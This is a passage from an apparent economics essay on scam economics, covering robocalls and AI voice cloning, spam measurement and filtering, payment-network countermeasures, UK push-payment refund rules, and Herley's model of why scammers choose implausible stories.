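| 2022 | 1.84 million | 0.89 million | 3.05 million |
| 2023 | 1.16 million | 0.73 million | 2.12 million |
| 2024 | 1.10 million | 0.76 million | 2.09 million |
| 2025 | 1.60 million | 0.80 million | 2.62 million |

The totals include complaints that did not specify the type of call. Robocall complaints fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2024, then rose by 46% in a year.

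YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimates that Americans received roughly 50 to 55 billion robocalls in each of the five years to 2025. The Joint Economic Committee (2026), in a letter to AT&T, cites YouMail's figure of nearly 52.5 billion for 2025. If the number of calls barely changed while complaints fell by half, complaints are not a good measure of how many calls swindlers make.

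One reason is that YouMail also counts lawful calls, such as appointment reminders and school closure notices, so illegal calls could have fallen while others rose. Another is that carriers now block or label many calls, and people are less likely to complain about calls that never reach them. The wireless carriers' trade association says its members block, label or identify 45 billion scam calls a year. People may also have given up reporting.

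*Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) found that spam robocalls reached a six-year high in 2025, the same year that the FCC shut out some 1,400 companies. Most of those removals came in August, too late to affect much of the year.

Robocalls have fallen somewhat in 2026. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put the total for the previous 12 months at 48.7 billion, the lowest since November 2022. Volume so far in 2026 was down about 13% on the year before. The decline is consistent with removing carriers having helped, but it could also have other causes. The improvement may already be fading. There were 4.35 billion robocalls in July, the most in a year, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that 2.13 billion of them were telemarketing and suspected scams.

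Blocking can help a lot and still leave a great many scam calls. If carriers stop nine calls in ten, a swindler has to place ten calls to get one through, so the cost of a delivered call rises from half a cent to 5 cents. To break even, a scheme that takes $100 per victim then needs one victim in every 2,000 delivered calls instead of one in 20,000, which is enough to make some such schemes unprofitable. But the median loss among victims who reported a telephone scam to the FTC in 2025 was $1,835. A scheme that takes that much per victim still needs only one victim in about 36,700 delivered calls, not counting the pay of anyone hired to talk to the people who answer.

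Some swindlers have moved to text messages. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, by one estimate the Congressional Research Service cites. Neither STIR/SHAKEN nor the FCC's database of providers covers texts. By 2025, texts were the most common way scammers first contacted victims who reported to the FTC, and calls were third.

The remaining calls also make the telephone less useful for everyone else. The FCC and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, advise people not to answer unknown numbers. People who follow that advice will avoid many scams but will sometimes miss a call from their doctor.

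### Artificial voices and a 1991 law

The 1991 Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress was thinking of recordings and the crude speech machines of the day. A caller might have argued that the Act did not cover a voice that an AI system generates during the call, because it isn't a recording. In February 2024, within weeks of the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial". Callers who use them therefore need the same consent as for any other robocall and must identify themselves.

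The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million for illegal spoofing. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025. Lingo Telecom, which had only carried the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million and agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly. The FCC did not need the ruling on AI voices for either penalty, because both cases were based on the calls' false caller ID.

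The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act in private lawsuits. Somebody who sues over an AI voice may therefore have to convince the judge that it counts as artificial. That should not be difficult, since a machine-made imitation of a human voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Congress could still remove the doubt. Two bills were pending as of May 2026, one of them on standards for AI-generated telephone messages. The other, the QUIET Act, would require callers to disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person and would raise the penalties for some violations.

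The ruling probably matters less for outright fraud, which was illegal long before 2024, because a swindler willing to commit fraud will not ask for consent to use an artificial voice. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a Senate committee that commercial tools can copy a person's voice from a short clip, often with few safeguards against misuse. A scammer can take the clip from social media, call a grandparent in the grandchild's voice and ask for money after a supposed car crash. In one case, the head of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary, believing that the caller was his boss.

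Cloned voices raise the share of people who pay, provided the listener cannot tell the clone from the real voice. Voice systems that can hold a conversation could also eliminate the sales room's remaining wages.

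## Email spam and the attempt to put a price back on messages

A robocall costs its sender about half a cent. In 2008 the market price for sending spam, or unsolicited bulk email, was a little under $80 per million messages, or less than a hundredth of a cent each. Researchers have also come closer to measuring the whole business for spam than for other kinds of deception, from the number of emails to the number of people who paid.

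### 350 million emails and 28 sales

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) got its numbers from inside Storm, a working spam botnet. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have taken over with malicious software. Most of Storm's computers collected their instructions through other infected machines, which relayed messages to and from the criminals' own servers. The researchers infected eight machines to act as relays. As instructions passed through, they changed the links in the emails to lead to their own copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy worked as far as the checkout, where it showed an error instead of asking for card details. Storm would have sent the same emails through other relays anyway.

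The pharmacy emails went out over 26 days.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 shopping baskets totaled $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. *Spamalytics* gives a rough cost of $250 to $1,000 per thousand items for advertising by post, so a mailing of the same size would have cost at least $87 million. Even at the 3-cent letter rate of 1851, postage alone would have been $10.4 million.

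The takings didn't cover the market price of sending the spam, which would have been more than $25,000. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so had free use of the computers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up their results suggests the pharmacy would have taken about $7,000 a day, or some $3.5 million a year if Storm never paused. These estimates rest on only 28 shopping baskets, and nobody knows how many of those customers would have paid.

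Storm also sent emails that claimed to link to an electronic postcard and tricked people into installing its software. The researchers replaced that software with a harmless program. About one postcard email in 265,000 led somebody to run the program, nearly 50 times the pharmacy's success rate. With the real software, each of these people would have given Storm another computer to send spam from.

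### A hundred dollars of harm for every dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so spam did roughly $100 of harm for each dollar it earned. The ratio would be higher if it included costs outside the United States.

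Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) object to treating all spam as waste. They argue that spam, apart from deceptive and malicious messages, is advertising that some people want to receive. This is a fair point, since some recipients did try to buy the advertised pills, and a product can be worth more to its buyer than its price. But even if buyers valued their purchases at ten times what they paid, the harm from spam would still be ten times the benefit.

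These figures also suggest an obvious remedy. A charge on spammers equal to 1% of the harm would have taken everything they earned.

### Postage paid in computing time

The computer scientists Dwork and Naor had proposed such a charge long before, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The paper opens with a complaint that one of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They proposed that the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each recipient of each message. They didn't want to charge money, because a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a stamp.

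The puzzle has to be fairly hard to solve and easy to check, and solving thousands of them must not reduce the work per message. One proposed puzzle uses square roots. The sender's computer turns the message, the recipient's address and the time into a number, say 13. It must find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by a fixed prime, say 23. The answer is 6, because 6 squared is 36, which is 23 plus 13. With a prime about 300 digits long, the best known methods need about a thousand multiplications to find the answer, but the recipient's computer needs only one to check it. The answer can't be reused for another email, because a different recipient or time gives a different number.

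If a puzzle took ten seconds, a computer running all day could send at most 8,640 emails. Friends on the recipient's list of approved senders could skip the puzzle. For other versions of the puzzle, Dwork and Naor designed a secret shortcut that a trusted agent could use on behalf of bulk senders who paid a fee.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day in equipment, electricity and internet access, and the spammer wants another $1 a day for the work. Advertisers were paying about 0.005 cents per email at the time, but they had once paid as much as 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought they could afford to do so again. If three recipients in 100,000 bought something, 0.1 cents per email came to $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead alone was worth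 $50. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer needs to send only 2,000 emails a day from each computer to make $2, and each puzzle must take 43 seconds to hold the number down to that.

The assumed response rate now looks much too high for spam like Storm's, which had a response rate hundreds of times lower. A lower rate would justify an easier puzzle. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because filters stopped most of Storm's emails before anyone could read them. In any case, spammers had found a way to avoid buying computers.

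The second calculation assumes that spammers control a million hijacked machines. Spammers were sending about 47 billion emails a day at the time. To cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, which would limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day. An honest user's computer sent about 60 emails a day on average, so it would spend nearly six hours a day on puzzles.

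Many honest senders could not have managed even that. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the limits would have stopped 0.6% to 1.6% of them from sending their usual daily email. Many people also turned on their computers only shortly before sending, and applied hourly, the limits would have affected 5% to 13%. The limits therefore did poorly on Surden's test of least constraint.

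According to the internet news site CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable. The researchers Camp and Liu tried to make it workable by taking the sender's reputation into account. When a computer sends email for the first time, the chance that it is sending spam is at least 95%. Requiring more work from new senders would spare most established ones, but a filter can use the same information without any puzzle. By 2004, Adam Back, who had independently invented a puzzle system called hashcash, was using solved puzzles only to help keep honest email out of the spam folder.

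### A law for senders with an address

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, and it took effect in January 2004. It allows businesses to email people without asking first, provided they stop when a recipient objects. Their emails must include a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe, and must not disguise the sender or use a misleading subject line. The Act also overrode a stricter California law that would have required consent in advance.

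Ordinary recipients cannot sue under the Act, unlike people who receive illegal robocalls. The FTC and other agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers enforce it. As with robocalls, the penalties did little to deter outright criminals such as Storm's operators.

Congress also asked the FTC to consider a Do Not Email registry. In 2004 the FTC advised against it, warning that spammers could use the registry as a list of working addresses. The agency wanted a reliable way to identify senders first.

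Spam kept growing, from 47 billion emails a day in mid-2004, by Laurie and Clayton's figures, to more than 120 billion a day in 2008, by an industry estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite. The estimates come from different companies, and spam might have grown faster without the law, but the Act did not make spam rare. Like the Do Not Call Registry, it succeeded mainly with lawful businesses, which put unsubscribe links in their emails and mostly honour them.

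### Filters raised the price of reaching an inbox

Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its pharmacy emails to test accounts. About one in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, on a slightly lenient setting, let through one in 763.

At $80 per million emails sent, each one that reached a Gmail inbox therefore cost $1.17, far more than a stamp. Getting one past the university's filter cost 6 cents. These figures come from a single campaign, and Storm's operators probably paid less than the market price. But filtering had done much of what Dwork and Naor wanted, and it put most of the cost on spammers. It harmed honest senders only when it mistook their email for spam.

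Filters look at the words and links in an email and at where it came from. One widely used blacklist included 81% of the Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries. Computers that were added after they began sending spam typically appeared on the list within an hour and a half. Spammers responded by hijacking more computers and sending more email. They could also still reach people through the many smaller mail systems that seemed to have no effective protection.

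Sender authentication made it harder to pretend that an email came from somebody else. It has three main parts:

- With SPF, the owner of an internet domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its email.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the recipient's server checks against a public key.
- With DMARC, the owner tells other mail systems what to do with an email that carries its domain in the "From" line but passes neither check for that domain.

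Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three in 2024. A swindler can still lie from a properly registered domain, just as he can on a signed telephone call. But authentication still helps filters, because a domain's reputation is of little use if anyone can send mail in its name.

### Closing the merchant's bank account

Filters try to stop spam from being delivered, but a spammer who sells something also has to collect the money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, identified sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases.

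One purchase of pills began with an email from a botnet called Grum. The link used a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. A computer in China directed visitors to the website, which was hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was hosted in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

Spammers could choose from many domains and computers, but few banks. A handful of banks handled payment for 95% of the goods that spam advertised in these three categories. One of them, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60% of the researchers' purchases, according to ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley. The banks also help explain why the pills arrived. If a shop took the money and sent nothing, customers would demand refunds through their card companies, and the shop could lose its account.

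*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why these accounts were so valuable. If a merchant disappears, its bank has to cover the refunds, so many banks refuse risky businesses. A payment company that accepts them might charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. It commonly holds back another 10% of revenue for three to six months in case of trouble. A spammer could replace a lost domain within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean losing hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and spending weeks finding another bank.

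Brand owners and card networks began to exploit this weakness around the time of the research. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product and report the sale to Visa or Mastercard, which identified the merchant's bank and told it to act or face a fine. In June 2011 Visa also classified online pharmacies as high risk and tightened its rules for banks that accepted them as customers.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales operations and their banks over two years. A focused campaign by software owners devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Efforts against pharmacies were less careful and did less damage, but some operations closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment or completed fewer sales. The difference suggests that somebody has to keep making test purchases and complaints as sellers open new accounts, because closing a few is not enough.

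The sellers adapted too. By 2016, as McCoy explained in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, crooked payment companies were trying to screen out investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through, and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

*Click Trajectories* had suggested a broader measure, which Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes. Card networks could automatically refuse payments to known spammers' accounts, as they already did for some online gambling. Discover noted the civil liberties problem. Unlike with a fraud order, a private company would decide whether to cut off a seller.

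Pressure on merchant accounts also works only if the customer pays by card. A swindler who persuades someone to make a bank transfer doesn't need a merchant account.

### When AI writes the spam

Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing about half the spam that Barracuda caught. Their estimate depends on software that guesses whether a person or a machine wrote an email. Filters can therefore catch a good deal of AI-written spam, but the estimate doesn't measure how much gets past them.

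Filters were already dealing with machine-made variety in 2008, when Storm filled in templates from word lists so that no two emails were the same. An LLM can vary messages much more convincingly, and can also tailor a message to one person. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) describes a test for filters built from 23,100 AI-generated variants of real emails. Two LLMs sorted these into phishing, ordinary spam and legitimate email, first from the text alone and then with the sender, links and attachments as well.

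*Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) gives results for a text-message filter in commercial use. In May 2026 the filter caught 91% of the spam in a set of 20,000 messages, but more than a fifth of the messages it flagged were legitimate. An earlier version caught nearly 94% but raised even more false alarms. When a filter catches 91% of spam, each message that gets through costs the spammer about 11 times as much. At 2008 email prices that is still less than a tenth of a cent, so a filter with this catch rate would not have stopped Storm.

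The paper proposes to examine when each sender's messages go out as well as what they say. A phone number that sends many messages at short, regular intervals looks suspicious however much the wording varies. The idea still needs testing. If it works, spammers will gain less from rewording their messages than from a cheap supply of new phone numbers.

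## Instant payment and the question of who bears the loss

Swindlers who don't want to depend on a merchant's card account can ask for a push payment, a transfer that the account holder orders. In push payment fraud, the real customer logs in and confirms the payment, so it passes the bank's usual security checks.

Any money that banks recover reduces the swindler's takings. Suppose a victim sends £1,000, and banks recover 16% of such payments by value. The swindler then keeps £840 on average, and the share of targets who must pay for the scheme to break even is 19% higher than if banks recovered nothing. If banks recovered 80%, the swindler would keep only £200 on average, and five times as many targets would have to pay as with no recovery. How much banks recover depends largely on how long the money stays where they can reach it.

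### When paying took days

A British cheque used to take several working days to clear because banks had to carry the paper to one another. A customer who had second thoughts, perhaps after a relative asked what the cheque was for, could ring the bank and stop it. The delay incidentally protected people who paid by cheque, but it exposed recipients to fraud. Swindlers paid with forged cheques and asked for some of the money back before the cheques bounced.

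Larger payments often meant a visit to a branch, where the cashier could ask questions. This check still works when customers go to a branch. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to their branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested both men. The scheme that trains branch staff to do this led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and stopped £58.8 million from reaching criminals, about £4,900 per call.

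Faster Payments, which British banks launched in 2008, moves money between accounts almost instantly at any hour. A victim can now send their savings to a swindler from home while the swindler tells them over the phone what to press. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This restores the delay only for suspicious payments, so it meets Surden's test of least constraint much better than slowing every transfer would.

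### Mule accounts and cryptocurrency

Most swindlers collect stolen money through mules, people who receive it in their own accounts and pass it on, often to a second layer of mules at other banks. Each transfer gives the banks another account to trace and freeze. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, found that firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

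Mules take a cut, and a bank may close their accounts once a victim complains. But mule accounts don't seem scarce. UK Finance's intelligence unit counted 12,438 mules whose activity banks had disrupted in 2025, when there were 519,433 fraudulent push payments. That is about 42 payments for each mule counted, although banks may have closed other accounts too.

A scammer can hide almost everything from a victim except where to send the money. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a system that takes advantage of this by having an LLM email known scammers while posing as a willing victim. A human operator reviewed each email before it was sent. The system contacted 2,638 scam addresses and got replies from 1,285. It had a disclosure rate of about 32% for details such as mule account numbers, which its operators passed to banks. The conversations also wasted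 the scammers' time, lasting ten days on average.

Cryptocurrency lets a swindler do without a receiving bank. Nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has recorded it, and anyone can set up a wallet without showing identification. Most victims start with ordinary money, though. They send it from their bank to an account in their own name at a cryptocurrency exchange, buy the currency there and transfer it to the swindler's wallet. The exchange is usually the last intermediary that can stop the payment.

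Tracing the money after a scam may not help the victim recover it. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes Simon, a widower who lost $800,000 to a fictitious woman he had met online. Reporters used leaked documents and wallet addresses to trace his money to a scam compound in Myanmar, but he has not got it back.

### Stolen cards and disputed cash withdrawals

American law had dealt with an older version of this problem. In 1970, when banks were mailing credit cards to people who had not asked for them, Congress limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. If a thief spent $1,000 on a stolen card, someone else had to bear at least $950 of the loss. A rule like this, which moves the loss from the victim to an intermediary, is called a liability shift.

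The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 extended the idea to debit cards and cash machines. Customers who report a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss are liable for at most $50. Most of those who take longer are liable for at most $500, but customers who leave a fraudulent withdrawal on their statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose whatever the thief takes after that.

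Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared how American and British banks dealt with disputed cash-machine withdrawals. An American bank had to refund the customer unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks tended to insist that their systems couldn't go wrong, which left customers to prove otherwise. John Munden, a police constable, complained about withdrawals he said he hadn't made, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal two years later.

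Anderson found that British banks' apparent advantage made them careless and that fraud spread. A bank that turns away every complaint doesn't learn where its machines are failing. American banks spent less on security and got more for their money. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other explanations, such as different machines or different criminals, but the incentive he described is plausible.

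British banks now bear most losses from unauthorised fraud. UK Finance says that victims get a full refund in more than 98% of cases. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way in 2025, and the average loss per case of card fraud has fallen from £410 to £158 in ten years. But the number of card fraud cases reached a record in 2025.

### Why American law stops at the "send" button

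The 1978 Act protects customers against transfers that someone else makes without their authority. Suppose a caller posing as the bank gets a customer to read out a passcode and uses it to transfer $2,000. The caller made the transfer, so the bank generally has to refund it. If the caller instead talks the customer into pressing "send", the customer made the transfer, and the Act generally doesn't require a refund.

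This distinction has some justification. A bank can check whether the right person is paying, but it can't easily tell whether a kitchen fitter is a crook or merely slow. The customer has at least spoken to the fitter. However, swindlers can choose which kind of fraud to commit, and the law gives banks much less reason to stop frauds in which the right person is tricked into paying.

The argument reached the courts over Zelle, an instant payment network that large American banks own through a company called Early Warning Services. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued the company along with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. The bureau alleged that the defendants had rushed the network out without proper safeguards, and that the three banks' customers had lost more than $870 million since Zelle's launch in 2017. It dropped the case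 in March 2025, after a change of administration, and cannot bring the same claims again.

New York's attorney general sued Early Warning Services that August, alleging that users had lost more than $1 billion between 2017 and 2023. A win for New York could make one network safer, but it would not change the 1978 definition. Few victims recover any money. Of the 58 Americans interviewed for Fortune's story, only one had, through a settlement with her bank.

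### Britain makes banks pay

Many British banks had promised refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68% of what their customers lost to push payment fraud, while other firms refunded 17%. Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024.

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that sent money from one British account to another by Faster Payments or by CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. They have 13 months to claim. The sending firm must normally refund them within five business days, and the receiving firm must bear half the cost.

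The maximum compulsory refund is £85,000. On a loss of £100,000, each firm pays £42,500 and the victim bears the remaining £15,000 unless the bank chooses to pay more. The Paypers reported that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it after the industry objected. The lower limit affects few people, since more than 99% of refundable claims fall below it.

Firms may deduct up to £100 from a claim. They may also refuse customers who did not take enough care, but Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) explains that this means gross negligence, not an ordinary mistake. Neither provision applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments for unlawful purposes and disputes with genuine traders. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's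 own accounts, and many cryptocurrency scams begin with such payments.

A refund costs the swindler nothing, so the rule can reduce fraud only if it gives firms a reason to stop suspicious payments and close mule accounts. The biggest change was therefore making the receiving firm pay a share of the refund. Before 2024, a bank that had given a mule an account generally paid nothing when stolen money passed through the account.

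### What happened to refunds and losses

Victims have recovered a larger share of their losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money in refundable claims. But that percentage leaves out claims that firms decided the rule did not cover. Customers made about 438,300 claims, and only 301,500 counted as refundable. Frontier Economics included most of the excluded losses and found that the refunded share rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it.

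A victim's chance of getting a refund still depends on the bank. Rates ranged from 21% to 94%, though some of the difference comes from how firms keep their records. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

Whether fraud fell depends on how one counts it. Frontier Economics, which sorted payments by the date of the scam, found that losses over Faster Payments were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. UK Finance sorts cases by the date the bank closes them, and also includes larger businesses and payments abroad. The table shows UK Finance's figures; those for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

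| Period | Losses | Losses without investment scams | Cases | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £460m | £352m | 232,427 | 62% |
| 2024 | £484m | £326m | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | £355m | 248,070 | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | £190m | 138,345 | 65% |

Investment scams explain much of the disagreement. Victims may take 18 months on average to report them, according to one claims company's cases, so many of the scams in the 2025 figures probably began before the rule. Excluding investment scams, losses in 2025 were about the same as in 2023.

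The 2026 figures are harder to explain away, with 25% more cases than in the first half of 2025. About 69% were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods or services that never arrive, and most people notice a missing parcel within weeks. Frontier Economics' data ended in September 2025, after small scams had begun to increase that spring and summer.

The stronger evidence for the rule is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most, as one would expect from Anderson's argument. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this might have happened anyway, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average and some firms were catching up from a poor start. But one firm said that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief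 executive to review its defences, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

Banks have had more success with some scams than others. Scams that divert a payment meant for somebody genuine, such as a solicitor, accounted for over half of total losses in 2020 and now account for under a quarter. Banks can catch many of these by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. Losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the swindler, for a fake investment or a car that doesn't exist, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. In these scams the payee's name can match the account, so the check doesn't reveal the fraud, just as a signed telephone call doesn't show that the caller is honest.

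### Careless customers, false claims and displaced fraud

Critics predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because firms told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they consider the customer careless. A January 2025 survey is stronger evidence, since only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed and it could not have made the others careless.

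That could change as more people learn about it, particularly for small online purchases, where a refund makes up for most of the harm. The optional £100 deduction, about 15% of the average purchase scam in 2025 (£671), gives customers some reason to be careful.

People can also make false claims. One friend could send another £5,000, report a scam, and split the refund. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false. They can't count the false claims that succeed, and a few suspect that these have increased. But the trick is hard to repeat, because the friend who receives the money looks like a money mule and may lose their account.

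The evidence for displacement is better. Consumers' losses from push payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million over the same period. That increase is weaker evidence, because it began well before the rule and cryptocurrency scams were growing for other reasons.

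Displacement matters a good deal to whether the rule was worth its cost. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million from the £73 million fall in fraud. When it also assumes that scams not yet reported fell at the same rate as the others, and that the rule caused all the growth in scam payments abroad, its estimate ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million.

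Frontier Economics still believes that the benefits exceed the costs, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. This seems right, though the margin is thin. The calculation also leaves out the distress that people avoid when a scam fails. A swindler who moves to cryptocurrency still faces some difficulty, because a victim who has to open an account at an exchange has more chances to reconsider than one who only has to press "send".

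### Refunds that depend on fault

In June 2026 Britain was still the only country that required refunds for push payment fraud, according to the Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers. Australia and Singapore make compensation depend on whether a company failed in its duties, and the European Union has chosen a mixture of the two approaches.

Australia's Parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Under the law, the government can require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that breaks its duties but have no automatic right to a refund. The duties did not take effect immediately because the government first had to designate the industries and write detailed codes for them.

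Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. A bank that neglects its duties, such as alerting customers to payments in real time, bears the whole loss. If the bank meets its duties but the phone company fails to block a fraudulent text as required, the phone company pays. If both meet their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers phishing that steals login details, but not payments that victims make themselves. Singapore has brought back delay for those payments. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict an account for up to 30 days if they believe its owner is about to send money to a scammer, even if the owner insists on paying.

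In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. Under the deal, banks would refund customers who paid a scammer posing as their bank, and would also be liable if they lacked the required fraud controls. Online platforms that failed to remove fraudulent content after learning of it would have to compensate banks for the refunds. The agreement still needed formal adoption, and the duties would apply only after a transition period.

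British banks want platforms to pay as well. UK Finance says that 66% of push payment cases in 2025 began online, though these made up only 32% of losses. UK Finance represents the companies that currently pay, but Anderson's reasoning supports its position. A platform that earns money from a swindler's advertisement and bears none of the loss has little reason to look closely at who is advertising.

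Rules based on fault can leave victims trying to show what went wrong inside a company whose records they can't see, as British cash-machine customers had to in the 1980s. Britain's rule spares them this by making the bank pay first. Combining that rule with the European approach to platforms would let the bank recover some of the money from a platform that had ignored a warning. The bank is much better placed than its customer to argue about fault.

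## Scams that need a long conversation

A swindler may spend weeks talking a customer into sending a payment. Cheap post, calls and email did little to reduce that work, but AI systems can now do much of the talking.

### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

In the best-known email scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune, then asks for fees to release it. The fortune is so often said to be in Nigeria that the country's name has become a warning. A scammer could just as easily claim to be writing from Portugal, yet *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) reports that 51% of the emails in one online collection of scams mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

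Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by the time scammers spend on replies. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to deal with everyone who answers. That time is wasted on the many who later realise it is a scam or refuse to send money. An absurd story puts most of these people off at the start, and those who still reply tend to be the most gullible and so the most likely to pay. The green goods swindlers had used their circular to select customers in much the same way.

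The table uses invented figures to compare an outlandish story with a plausible one, each emailed to a million people. Each victim pays $2,000, and sending the emails is free.

| | Outlandish story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 200 | 5,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 20 |
| Takings | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Result at $20 per conversation | $16,000 profit | $60,000 loss |
| Result at 2 cents per conversation | $19,996 profit | $39,900 profit |

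At $20 per conversation, the scammer does better with the outlandish story, even though it brings in only half as many victims, because the plausible story attracts 4,980 people who talk but never pay.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely make money, while a few scammers with better stories earn much more. The objection is fair, because Herley shows that an absurd story can be more profitable, not that scammers chose it for that reason. But the argument about the cost of replies holds whatever their reason for mentioning Nigeria.

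### Why rare victims are hard to find

Herley's model divides people into potential victims, who will pay if the scammer works on them, and everyone else, who never will. The scammer can't tell them apart for certain but can guess from clues such as where they live or how they reply. Let *d* be the density of potential victims, meaning their share of the population. Let *t* be the share of potential victims the scammer works on, and *f* the share of everyone else. If each victim brings a net gain of *G* and each wasted conversation costs *C*, the average return per person in the population is

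*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*.

A scammer who works on everybody profits only if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). This is the break-even success rate with no penalty, since *G* + *C* is what the victim pays. When potential victims are rarer than that, the scammer has to be selective.

A selective scammer misses some people who would have paid. The scammer starts with the most promising targets and works down the list. Each further group contains fewer potential victims and more time-wasters, so at some point the next group costs more than it brings in. When potential victims are rarer, the scammer reaches that point sooner and so finds a smaller share of them.

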